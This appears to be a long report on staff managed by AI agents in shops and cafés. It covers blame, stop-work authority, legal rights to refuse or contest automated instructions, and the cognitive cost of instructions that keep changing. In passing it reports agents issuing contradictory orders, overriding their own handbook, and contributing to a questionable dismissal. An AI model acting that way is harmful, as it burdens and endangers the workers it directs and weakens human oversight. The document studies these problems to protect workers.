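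Software that allocates work can also leave workers with fewer people to ask. The crew member who had questioned the station assignments told the interviewers that he missed his connections with managers and even with other workers. People had used those connections to ask questions, negotiate exceptions and learn how things were done. A worker who is unsure about an instruction often wants to ask somebody "Does this look right to you?" before she does anything as formal as pressing a button. If she can only ask the system that sent the instruction, she has lost the easiest way to test her doubt.

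The same crew member described a form of silent repair. The crew followed the system for a while when somebody came to check, then went back to working as they preferred. The employer would learn from these visits that the crew sometimes disobeyed, but perhaps not why the schedule was bad.

Five people is a small sample, and they worked with scheduling, hiring and resource-allocation systems rather than agents like Luna that run a whole business. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports related worries from six workshops where 23 managers and workers imagined AI copies of managers. Participants expected less informal contact and were anxious about accountability. Because they were making predictions about imagined workplaces, their responses are better evidence of what people fear than of what happens in practice.

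The anxiety about accountability has a basis in older accidents. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame falls on a person with limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that human operators can similarly absorb blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected and abruptly left the pilots to fly the plane.

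Her argument rests on a few well-known cases, so it cannot show how often this happens. Operators do make mistakes and sometimes deserve the blame. The concept is most useful after an accident, for asking whether the person being blamed had the information, time and authority to prevent it. The British subpostmasters who had to pay for Horizon's false shortfalls plainly did not.

Stop-work authority can create a moral crumple zone. According to Havinga and colleagues, such policies often require workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which also gives the employer a way to hold them accountable after an accident. ISHN's *Worker engagement requires enabling workers to speak up*, a trade magazine commentary, describes organisations that name the worker's failure to stop as the root cause of an incident. A café worker could then need a very strong reason to reject the agent's order and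 still be blamed for following it.

Pay can further discourage workers from stopping. Suppose the café pays its worker $2 for each order she prepares, and she prepares 12 an hour. A hold that takes her ten minutes costs her two orders, or $4. If she stops every time she has a doubt, about 41 times in 1,000 instructions, she loses $164. The café gains about $10,300 from those stops, but she receives none of that money.

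An automated rating can penalize a worker for stopping even if she is paid by the hour. If it scores her by completed orders per hour, the ten-minute stop will count as slow work. If the score also affects which shifts she gets, the stop could cost her more than $4, and she may not know how much. Targets can have a similar effect without any software. ISHN's *The stop work authority approach* lists supervisors' emphasis on completing tasks among the possible reasons workers ignore their authority to stop.

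### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Researchers have tested training more than the other remedies, with discouraging results. Airlines developed crew resource management, which teaches crews to communicate and work together, and early versions heavily emphasised assertiveness with superiors. Havinga and colleagues report that some programmes made people more willing to challenge a superior during training exercises, but they also cite reviews that found this kind of training as a whole did not improve safety, inside or outside aviation. Accidents are rare, so a modest benefit could be hard to detect, but even effective training would not give workers someone to call or a manager who listens.

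The evidence that written authority to stop work helps is mixed. The gas workers found it useful to have a policy to cite, while the water crews seldom needed one. A policy may matter most when a worker has to resist someone who wants the job finished. It takes little effort to write and is probably worth having, but neither study tested whether introducing one led to more stops or fewer accidents.

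There is better, though qualified, evidence for responding visibly when staff raise problems. Anita Tucker and Sara Singer ran a randomised trial, *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (2015), in which senior hospital managers visited the front line, asked staff about problems and worked with them on solutions. The 18-month programme involved 56 work areas and, on average, made performance worse. Areas did better if they tackled easy problems first or made a senior manager responsible for getting problems fixed. These comparisons were not randomised, so the better-run areas may simply have chosen better methods. But it seems plausible that asking staff about problems and then failing to fix them confirms their belief that speaking up is futile.

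This is another reason to have people ready to answer reports before launching a pause channel. Telling the worker what happened to her report takes little effort, and it helps most if the report led to a change. In the fridge example, moving the notice to the right door the same afternoon would do more to prompt the next report than a month of encouragement.

The case for guaranteeing pay during a stop seems to be based on argument rather than a trial. The argument is strong for piece-rate workers, because the café could cover the $164 and keep nearly all of its $10,300 gain. The café should also leave the stopped time out of any rating. Some workers might then place holds to get a rest, but the employer could look into unusual patterns without docking everyone's pay. Andon Labs guarantees its staff's wages, but nobody can tell how much this affects their willingness to object without comparing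 them with staff at a similar shop that has no guarantee.

Protection from reprisal is also mostly a recommendation. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* advises employers to investigate after each stop and to support and thank the worker, and mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation. Legal protection may reassure some of them, but workers also fear harms that are hard to prove in court, such as a reputation for being difficult. The essay *Be a Model, Not a Critic* lists labels that people associate with speaking up, including "trouble maker" and "loose cannon". The water operators seem to have trusted their employer because they had seen what happened to colleagues who stopped work. A new business has no such history, so how it responds to the first few false stops may matter more than its written policy.

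Havinga and colleagues would rather make stopping part of ordinary work. They suggest teaching new staff when to hand a job over, involving workers in planning, and giving them another way to get the job done. Their evidence is observational and comes from one utility, where dispatchers already expected crews to hand jobs back. Their findings would not transfer easily to a café where the only person on shift has nobody to take over. But software could supply some of the alternatives. When the barista places a hold on the chicken, the app could immediately offer her a lunch menu without it, so she can stop the bad instruction and still serve customers.

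## What legal right does a worker have to refuse or contest an automated instruction?

A barista who puts a hold on the chicken depends on her employer's goodwill unless the law protects her. Many countries have long protected workers who stop work that endangers them. Only some workers have a right to have automated decisions about them reviewed, and that right is recent. Very few laws let an ordinary worker halt a process because it endangers somebody else, so that power mostly comes from the employer. Whistleblower law may still protect a worker who reports the danger or refuses to take part.

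### Leaving dangerous work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted Convention 155 on occupational safety in 1981. Article 13 protects a worker from "undue consequences" if she leaves a situation that she has reasonable justification to believe presents an imminent and serious danger to her life or health. Under Article 19 she must report the danger to her supervisor immediately, and the employer can't make her go back while the danger continues. She is protected even if she is mistaken, as long as her belief was reasonable.

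The United States has not ratified the convention but has a similar rule. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool plant in Ohio refused to step onto a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. A colleague had fallen through it and died less than two weeks earlier. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. In Whirlpool v. Marshall (1980), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the federal regulation that protects such refusals. The regulation applies if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury, there is no time to bring in an inspector, and the worker has no reasonable alternative. Where possible, the worker must also have asked the employer to correct the danger.

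The Court stressed that the regulation gives workers little power. It doesn't require the employer to pay them for work they refuse, and they can't use it to make the employer repair the screen or keep other people off it. They also risk discipline if a court later decides their fear was unreasonable.

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 goes further. It protects employees who leave because of a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent, and those who take appropriate steps to protect "other persons" from such a danger. In Masiak v City Restaurants (1999), where a chef had refused to cook food he considered unfit to eat, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" includes the public. That ruling comes unusually close to protecting the barista with the chicken, although she would still have to show that she reasonably believed the danger was serious and imminent.

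These rules apply to an agent's instruction as much as to a foreman's, but some cover only employees. In June 2026 the ILO adopted a treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (Convention 193). Its Article 5 extends the right to leave imminent and serious danger to everyone, including the self-employed, who works through a digital labour platform such as a delivery app.

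A worker may also face a target that she can meet only by working unsafely. A California Senate analysis describes an existing state law that bars employers from imposing a quota that prevents compliance with safety law, or from punishing a worker for missing such a quota. Most piece rates and ratings put less direct pressure on workers not to stop, so a ban on unsafe quotas would not remove that pressure.

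### Having an automated decision reviewed

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) has some of the most detailed rules on challenging automated decisions about workers. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough people overseeing their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline these overseers for overriding a decision. Only a human may decide to suspend a worker's account, end her contract or do something equally harmful to her. Under Article 11, she can ask the platform to explain and review an automated decision, and it must answer a request for review within two weeks.

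The directive therefore gives the courier a right to question a decision and gives somebody else the power to change it. Two weeks is quick for a disputed dismissal but too long for an instruction she has to follow in the next ten minutes. Article 12 is more relevant here, because it forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put workers under undue pressure or endanger their health, but it doesn't give the courier a way to halt the system.

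Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to a Hungarian news report, 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had implemented parts of it. Eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft a few days before the deadline, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). A directive does not by itself bind a private company, so couriers in those countries generally have to wait for national legislation.

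Baristas at Andon Café in Stockholm would probably fall outside the directive anyway. *EU Platform Work Directive*, a guide by the law firm Littler, lists four conditions a business must meet to count as a platform. It must use automated monitoring or decision-making, organise paid work as an essential part of its service, provide the service at the recipient's request, and provide it at least partly at a distance by electronic means. Walk-in customers who buy a coffee are not served at a distance, even if an AI agent manages the baristas.

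Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, an essay on a legal blog, questions this boundary because ordinary employers also use software to manage people. It cites an OECD survey in which 90 per cent of American managers worked at firms with at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the European countries surveyed. The EU's data protection regulation applies beyond platforms, but its Article 22 is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer might avoid it by involving a person in the decision, even if that person mostly follows the software's recommendation.

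Convention 193 could eventually cover more workplaces than the directive. It defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work for a service that somebody requests, whether the work happens online or in a particular place. The service need not be provided at a distance, so a government could arguably apply the definition to an AI-run café, although the negotiators mainly had app-based work in mind. Under Article 15, workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work. They can also request a review if the platform withholds money, suspends their account or dismisses them. The platform must provide "appropriate human involvement", but the treaty does not specify how much authority the human needs.

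The convention passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). It binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it cannot take effect before June 2027. The American government voted against it, according to The National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026), so it is unlikely to help staff at the San Francisco shop.

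California's SB 947 covers ordinary employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, the employer can use the result only if a human corroborates it, and must tell the employee in writing that it used the system and whom she can contact. She can also ask for a description of the data about her.

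This is a real improvement, but the human may use the same data that produced the recommendation. In a case like the dismissal at Andon Market, a reviewer could confirm the lateness from the clock-in times without reading the messages in which the agent had excused it. The penalty is $500 per violation, a small sum for a large employer. Lawmakers also weakened the bill. The amendments in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) removed workers' express right to sue for damages and gave them only a description of twelve months of their data instead of a copy.

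### Who may interrupt a high-risk AI system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes much closer to a pause channel. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people assigned to oversee them can disregard, override or reverse an output and, where appropriate, halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also tell affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at their workplace. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

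The Act thus gives the power to stop the system to the assigned overseer, not to every worker. At a company like Andon Labs, the overseer would most likely be an engineer, and a barista would have to persuade the engineer to act. An employer could instead train and assign an overseer on each shift, so that someone on site could stop the system. Even without that, a barista's report might give the employer grounds under Article 26 to suspend the system.

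A worker's rights under the Act depend largely on whether the system is classed as high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that select job applicants, influence dismissals, monitor performance, or allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. An agent that hires and evaluates baristas would probably qualify, but a program that only orders stock probably would not, even if its orders were dangerous.

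None of this helps a worker yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### When a nurse disagrees with the software

Adam Hart relied on his professional judgement when he refused to give the fluids in Nevada. California has now given such judgement some legal support. AB 1979, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 947, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" so that licensed providers, including nurses, can still exercise independent judgement when an AI system informs a patient's care. It also bars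 these employers from using AI to instruct unlicensed staff in clinical work that requires a licence.

An April draft of the bill was stronger. It would have required employers to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on such a system, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill.

A separate bill, AB 2575, would have barred employers from retaliating against workers, including a nurse in Hart's position, solely for overriding or relying on a clinical system's output, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). A California Legislature analysis adds that the worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. The bill would also have directly remedied the moral crumple zone, because if a patient sued, whoever built or deployed the system could not have escaped liability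 by arguing that a health worker should have overridden it.

Newsom vetoed AB 2575 but praised its aims and urged legislators to return to them, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). An older California law gives nurses some protection by barring health facilities from punishing staff who complain about the quality of care, so a nurse who overrides the software would be wise to report her concern as well. But AB 1979 has no anti-retaliation rule of its own, and a nurse who expects a long argument about which older law covers her may give the drug despite her concern.

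### A worker told to sell contaminated food

Suppose an AI agent tells a shop assistant in San Francisco to sell 40 jars of pesto at half price. Several lids are bulging, which can be a sign of botulism, and she thinks the whole batch is contaminated. The agent's stock record lists the batch as safe.

The rule in Whirlpool v. Marshall wouldn't help her, because selling the jars endangers the customers, not her. The new Californian rules on automated decisions wouldn't help much either, because the agent has so far made a decision only about the pesto, not about her. SB 947 forbids employers to use automated systems to violate labour, workplace safety, employment or civil rights law, but it doesn't list food law. In Britain, she could rely on the chef's case.

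Once in force, SB 947 would require a human to corroborate any recommendation by the agent to fire her for refusing to sell the jars. But the human could easily confirm that she had refused, so she would need another law to show that she was entitled to refuse.

Whistleblower law is a worker's best protection. The federal Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 protects employees of businesses that handle food if they refuse an assigned task they reasonably believe would break federal food law. A shop that receives and stores jars of pesto probably counts as such a business. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also protects a worker who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation. But a state appeal court held in Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles (2019) that a worker who refuses to take part in an activity must show that it really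 would have broken the law.

If a laboratory later found the pesto harmless, state law would still protect her report but might not protect her refusal, for which she would then have to rely on the federal Act. That Act requires a reasonable belief, whereas in the café example a 4 per cent chance of a fault was enough to justify a hold. A worker with only a slight suspicion may therefore be right to stop the sale but have a weak legal case.

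A worker should also report the problem to a human. The Californian statute protects reports to a government agency, to a "person with authority over the employee", or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. An AI agent may have authority over her in practice, but a court probably would not consider it a person, so a report made only to the agent might not be protected.

Even if all these laws protect her job, none lets her take the jars off sale, so a colleague can still sell them. A local food inspector can impound them, but customers may have bought several before the inspector arrives.

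Swedish law comes closer to giving her the power she needs. Under the Work Environment Act, a safety representative, a worker chosen to speak for colleagues on safety, can halt work that immediately and seriously endangers an employee's life or health if the employer doesn't correct the danger at once. The work stays halted until the Work Environment Authority makes a decision, and the representative isn't liable for the cost of the stop. The power covers only danger to employees, so a representative at the Stockholm café couldn't use it to keep bad food from customers. A legislature could extend it to cover danger to customers, with a food inspector deciding whether the sale resumes.

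## What does it cost a person to follow automated instructions that keep changing?

An instruction that contradicts yesterday's can make a job harder even if it is lawful and safe. Before acting, the worker has to notice the change, decide which version applies and stop herself from following the old one out of habit. These steps add to her cognitive load, the demand a task makes on limited attention and working memory (the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at once).

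Human managers change procedures too, but they usually have to rewrite a sheet and brief people, which discourages daily changes. An AI agent can send a new version with every message. It may also contradict a rule it has lost track of, as Luna did when it excused lateness that its handbook penalised. Psychologists have measured several negative effects of such changes quite precisely, though mostly in tasks that take about a second.

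### How researchers measure load

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After a task, a person rates its mental, physical and time demands, her effort, her frustration and how well she thinks she did. In the full version she also compares these six items in pairs, and her choices determine how much each rating counts toward a single score. The questionnaire is cheap and can reveal frustration that task times don't show. But she answers from memory, so her ratings may not reflect ten bad minutes in a quiet afternoon. She may also give low ratings if she thinks her manager will take a high score to mean she can't cope.

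A second task measures spare attention more directly. While the worker does her job, she presses a pedal whenever she hears a tone. If the job takes up more of her attention, she tends to respond later or miss more tones. But the tones can disrupt the job, and few shops would accept this test while customers are waiting. People also differ in which task they neglect, and a tone competes more with spoken instructions than with written ones.

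Mental effort also tends to widen the pupils and make the heartbeat more regular. Sensors can record both signs continuously without asking the worker anything. But pupils also respond to light, and the heart responds to lifting boxes and to angry customers, so in a shop it would be hard to tell which changes came from mental effort.

The measures can also disagree when both are accurate. A worker who tries harder may process as many refunds as before but rate the work as more effortful. A manager who looked only at refunds per hour would conclude that the new instructions had not made the job harder.

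### Practice works best when a signal keeps its meaning

Someone who has handled a thousand refunds the same way hardly thinks about the steps. In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) distinguish controlled processing, which takes attention but is easy to redirect, from automatic processing, which takes little attention but is hard to change once learned. On their account, a response becomes automatic if the same signal always requires it.

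In their experiments, people memorised up to four characters and then looked for them in a rapid series of 20 displays. Under consistent conditions, a character used as a target was never used as a distractor. Under varied conditions, the same character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. With consistent targets, performance hardly depended on how many characters people had to remember or look at. With varied targets, performance was worse throughout and fell sharply as the number of characters rose.

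The consistent targets in the first experiments were also easier to spot because they were digits among letters. Shiffrin and Schneider therefore ran another experiment with consonants only. Four people learned to look for letters from one half of the alphabet and ignore letters from the other half. Over 1,500 trials, the share of targets they found rose from just over 50 per cent to about 90 per cent, and their false alarms fell from about 12 per cent to 3 per cent. At first they had to keep rehearsing the letters, but after about 600 trials they noticed they had stopped. They eventually did well with displays that lasted 120 milliseconds, whereas the researchers estimated that someone searching deliberately would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds.

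Then the researchers swapped the two halves of the alphabet. They told the participants about the swap, but the share of targets participants found still dropped well below its level on the first day, before they had practised. Participants needed about 2,100 trials to reach 90 per cent again, compared with about 900 the first time.

When earlier learning makes a new task harder, psychologists call it negative transfer. It suggests that when a company reverses a familiar procedure, its most experienced staff may do worse than newcomers for a while, even if they have read and understood the announcement. A manager could easily mistake their difficulty for stubbornness.

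The experiment involved only four people, and a shop assistant usually has time to read a reminder, so the figure of 2,100 trials can't be used to estimate how long recovery would take in a shop. Other researchers have found that people can search without slowing under load after a much smaller amount of consistent practice, so practice may not be the whole explanation. But the basic result is worrying for anyone who works under an agent that keeps changing its instructions. The four participants recovered because the new rule stayed in place for 2,400 trials. If a rule keeps alternating, the worker may never get past having to rehearse it to herself.

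### Switching, and being ready to switch

Alternating between two tasks slows people down even when they know exactly when the next change will come. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, showed people pairs of characters, such as a letter and a digit. People had to say either whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant, or whether the digit was odd or even. In five of the six experiments, the task changed on every second trial, so people could predict each change.

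People were slower just after each change. Increasing their preparation time up to 0.6 seconds reduced the delay, but a large delay remained even with 1.2 seconds. The delay affected only the first trial of the new task. Rogers and Monsell concluded that people can make part of the adjustment in advance but complete it only when the next item appears. People were also slower when the pair included a character that belonged to the other task. Monsell's review *Task switching* (2003) adds that people usually make more errors after a switch.

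A much larger experiment separated the impairment caused by switching tasks from the impairment caused by knowing that a switch might come. For *Component processes in task switching* (LaPlume, Reimers and Wiseheart, 2022), 12,533 people sorted pictures of faces online by gender or emotion, following a one-word instruction on the screen. Each task had two possible instructions ("gender" or "sex", and "emotion" or "feeling"), so the researchers could change the wording without changing the task.

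| Situation | Average response time | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Only one task, same word | 534 milliseconds | |
| Same task and word as before, but a switch is possible | 753 milliseconds | 219 |
| Same task as before, but a different word | 902 milliseconds | 149 |
| A different task | 1,085 milliseconds | 183 |

Having to be ready for a switch slowed people the most, even when nothing changed. A new word for the same task slowed them almost as much as a real change of task. When no switch was possible, the new word added only 25 milliseconds, presumably because people could ignore it. Agents built on language models may phrase the same request differently each time, so a worker who knows that the procedure sometimes changes has to work out whether "process the return" means the same as yesterday's "issue the refund".

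LaPlume and colleagues describe the total as a 108 per cent decrease in productivity, which can't be right, because taking twice as long halves a person's output. The figure also applies only to judgements that take half a second to begin with. If a refund takes two minutes, another half-second adds less than 1 per cent. The researchers also excluded more than 12,000 attempts because of high error rates, so the averages may leave out the people who found switching hardest.

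Some of the apparent cost of switching tasks is really a benefit of repetition. Schmidt and Liefooghe (2016), in *Feature Integration and Task Switching*, found that the cost shrank once they controlled for repeated items, responses and cues. The distinction is important for theories of how people switch tasks, but less so for an employer, because a worker whose instructions keep changing loses the benefit of repetition too.

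### Old habits and hidden modes

Half a second of delay is harmless in most jobs, but a wrong movement may cause harm. Besnard and Cacitti (2005), in *Interface changes causing accidents*, studied negative transfer, in which old habits cause errors in a new setting. They looked at a steelworks accident involving someone who was used to a machine's old controls and made an error after they were changed. A worker who has always pressed the left button to open a clamp may press it without thinking on a machine where the left button closes it. The risk is probably greatest when the machine otherwise looks the same, because nothing prompts her to slow down.

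A single machine can cause the same trouble if its controls do different things in different states, which engineers call modes. A mode error is an action that would have been right in another mode. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, draw on their studies of airline pilots, who have to keep track of many modes. In one study, just before 20 pilots took off in a flight simulator, the researchers asked them how they would abort the take-off at 40 knots.

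On that aircraft, the Boeing 737-300, an automatic system pushes the throttles to take-off power until the plane reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls them back before then without disconnecting the system, the system pushes them forward again. Above 64 knots, they stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the system when they described what they would do. Of the four who did, one thought it was simply standard procedure and did not know why it mattered.

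The pilots were only describing an aborted take-off, and some might have reacted correctly if they had felt the throttles move under their hands. The researchers designed the flight to expose known difficulties, so it can't show how often such errors happen on ordinary flights. Experience helped with some errors. Five of the six pilots still training on the aircraft forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering new settings, compared with two of the 14 who already flew it.

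Sarter and Woods also discuss a crash at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot apparently selected a lower altitude without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had previously set. Within that range, selecting a lower altitude also let the engines go to idle. The crew discovered the problem only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

In this case the effect of the pilot's action depended on something the aircraft had done by itself. Software that directs staff can create the same problem. Suppose a café worker taps "received" whenever a delivery arrives. For months this only updates the stock record, but then the agent starts using the tap to approve payment to the supplier. If she taps "received" for a crate of spoiled tomatoes, as she would have before, the café now pays for it.

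### One refund, two procedures

These effects add up differently in a real job, where looking things up takes much longer than reacting to a letter on a screen. A shop assistant might handle 40 refunds a day. Under one procedure, she scans the receipt and presses "Refund", the money goes back to the customer's card, and the item goes back on the shelf. Under the other, she scans the item's tag and presses the same button, the till prints a voucher, and the item goes into a box for inspection. The agent that runs the shop switches between them about twice a day, at no fixed time, to learn which brings more customers back. She can find out which one applies from the agent's latest message in the staff app.

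| Moment | With one stable procedure | What alternation adds |
|---|---|---|
| A customer puts a lamp on the counter | She reaches for the receipt | She opens the app, finds the latest message and reads it |
| The customer explains what is wrong | She listens | She also keeps the current procedure in mind |
| She starts the refund | She scans out of habit | She may have to stop herself from scanning the wrong thing |
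| She presses "Refund" | The till does what she expects | She checks whether it will pay the card or print a voucher |
| The customer asks a question | She gives her usual answer | She explains why his friend got money back that morning |
| She puts the lamp away | It goes on the shelf | She recalls whether it belongs on the shelf or in the box |

Suppose looking up the procedure takes 15 seconds and correcting the wrong kind of refund takes ten minutes. If she never looks, she will discover each change by making a mistake, and she will spend about 20 minutes a day correcting those mistakes. If she looks every time, she will spend ten minutes a day checking. She should therefore look every time, even though she will find that nothing has changed in about 38 of her 40 checks.

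The rule for stopping a process also applies to checking the instructions. She should check whenever the chance that they have changed since the last refund exceeds 2.5 per cent, which is the 15 seconds a check takes divided by the ten minutes lost to a mistake. In this shop, that means checking if the instructions change more than once a day. If they change less often, she saves time by relying on habit and accepting an occasional mistake.

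Now suppose the till shows the current procedure beside the button and announces each change in a notice that takes 15 seconds to read. If she can rely on the notices, she spends only 30 seconds a day on them. She lost the other nine and a half minutes because she didn't know whether anything had changed, much as people in the face-sorting experiment did worse when they had to be ready to switch.

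If her refunds normally take two minutes each, ten minutes of checking adds an eighth to the time she spends on them. That is far more than the laboratory delays would suggest, and it doesn't include the effort of remembering and holding back, or the customers' annoyance, which she has to deal with although she didn't choose either procedure.

### Evidence from workplaces

Some nuclear power stations have replaced paper procedures in their control rooms with computer-based ones. The computer can keep the operator's place, show the readings a step requires and, in some versions, work out the next step. This leaves the operator with less to remember and check, but it can also add to both, because a screen shows only part of a long procedure and the operator may have to move between displays to see later steps.

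Comparing screens with paper mainly tests how to present a procedure, though, and the refund problem comes from the procedure's content. Nuclear plants control content separately by treating each procedure as an official document, and qualified people review and approve every revision before operators use it. If an agent writes a new message for each task, there may be no revision for anyone to review.

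Factories are giving workers digital instructions more often. *Risks and Opportunities of AI-Based Worker Management Systems* (2024), a case study for the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes a Belgian plant that builds about one car a minute. The study is based on ten visits, 17 interviews and many informal conversations. Software at the plant sets the order of workers' movements. Some workers hear their instructions through a headset, and others follow lights that show which part to pick up.

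Workers generally liked this help and said that it prevented mistakes. That is plausible, since a light above the right bin means they don't have to remember which bin it is. But some team leaders and more senior managers thought that people who relied too heavily on the system became inattentive and alienated, which might lead to mistakes or accidents. The plant moved workers between stations partly for this reason.

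The system caused stress mainly when it failed or demanded too much at once. Some workers couldn't finish a task because the software didn't recognise their spoken reply, perhaps because of noise, and they lost time they needed. A faulty sensor could repeatedly set off andon calls that a team leader had to answer. One worker reported hearing the system's voice after hours and sleeping badly when new to the job.

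The plant calculates its own measure of workload by giving every movement a standard time, in units of 36 milliseconds, and adding up the times for each station. The total is useful for planning, but it would probably be the same whether a worker repeated one familiar sequence or had to work out each time which of two sequences applied. An employer who relied on it could change instructions daily without seeing any rise in measured workload.

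EU-OSHA did not measure cognitive load or study contradictory instructions, so its report can't show how much such instructions strain workers. EU-OSHA also warns that the people who suffered most may have missed the interviews because they were on sick leave or had already left. The plant's limit on training is suggestive, however. Each worker is trained for at most four stations, because the plant expects people who move between more of them to lose efficiency.

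Research on contradictory demands goes back to the 1960s, when organisational psychologists began to study them as role conflict. They usually measure it with a questionnaire that includes questions such as whether employees get incompatible requests from two or more people. Surveys have tended to link role conflict more strongly to strain and dissatisfaction than to poor performance, possibly because employees compensate with extra effort. But unhappy employees may also notice or report more contradictions, so these surveys can't easily show whether role conflict causes the strain and dissatisfaction.

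The questions also assume that the incompatible requests come from different people. An employee who gets conflicting requests from two managers can at least ask them to resolve the conflict. An agent may make both requests itself, and if the employee asks which one is right, it may respond with a third request.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the load on staff whom an AI agent directs. Experiments on inconsistent advice from language models have mostly tested whether people believe or follow it, rather than how tiring it is to work under. The accounts of the shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm describe many contradictory or ill-judged messages, but they include no questionnaire scores or secondary-task measurements of the load. Any estimate of it, including that it is negligible, is therefore a guess based on other kinds of work.

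### Which changes are worth making

A procedure can require different actions in different cases and still be consistent. If refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, a shop assistant can tell from the price what to do. She has more to learn than she would with a single rule, but the same price always calls for the same action, so practice will make it easier. She runs into trouble when she has to treat two customers with the same lamp and the same receipt differently and nothing at the counter shows why.

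Sometimes an employer should change what a familiar signal means anyway. If the manufacturer announces that the lamp can overheat, staff must immediately stop putting returned lamps back on the shelf, even if they do it by habit. Relearning is a real burden on them, but a small one compared with the risk of a fire.

Changing the refund procedure twice a day to see which version customers prefer is much harder to justify. The shop could run each version for a week, which would mean one change instead of about ten in a five-day week. A chain could use a different version in each of two shops, so nobody would have to alternate. Either method would be less precise, since weeks and shops differ in other ways, but the burden of the agent's more precise test seems small only because the agent doesn't count the assistant's time and effort.

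Announcing a change in advance should help, though Rogers and Monsell's results suggest that it won't fully prevent the drop in performance. The first few cases under a new rule need extra care, so a quiet hour is a better time to introduce it than the middle of a queue. An employer can also suspend speed targets for a day or two and let experienced staff practise, because they have the strongest habits to overcome.

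The worker also needs to see which version is in force without searching for it. The till could show the date of the current procedure and mark what has changed, and someone should remove the old sheet from the wall. Plain labels are better than codes. LaPlume and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which changing the cue no longer impaired performance when the cue clearly indicated the task. "Refund to card" and "Print voucher" would therefore be better as separate buttons than as one button with two meanings. The agent should also use fixed wording for routine tasks, so that new wording reliably means a new instruction.

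Notices can be useful even if some fail to appear. If one in four were missing in the refund example, the assistant would face an unannounced change about every other day. She would still do better to trust the notices than to look up every refund, though she would lose about five minutes a day to the resulting mistakes. But someone should fix the fault, because she would trust the notices less each time one failed to appear.

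Stating the reason for a change also helps. An assistant who knows that returned lamps go into the box because some of them overheat can apply the rule to a lamp with no label, and she can object if the box is next to a heater. None of the experiments described here tested the effect of giving reasons, so the case for it is mostly common sense. A language model can produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the change, so it is better to link the notice to something she can check, such as the manufacturer's recall.

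## Does a loaded worker still catch the system's failures?

A shop assistant who has to look up the refund procedure for every customer has less attention left to notice that the agent has priced a $90 lamp at $9. The erratic instructions that tire her may also make her less likely to catch the agent's errors. But a barista who has just seen the agent order 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove will probably read its next order carefully, while one whose agent has been right for six months may have stopped reading its orders. The second barista shows automation complacency, which is the tendency to check an automated system less after coming to expect it to be right.

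There is evidence for both effects, but most of it comes from people who supervise a machine rather than people who carry out its orders.

### Steady software and inattentive people

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on complacency. Forty people spent four half-hour sessions at a simple desktop flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised software that monitored the aircraft's gauges.

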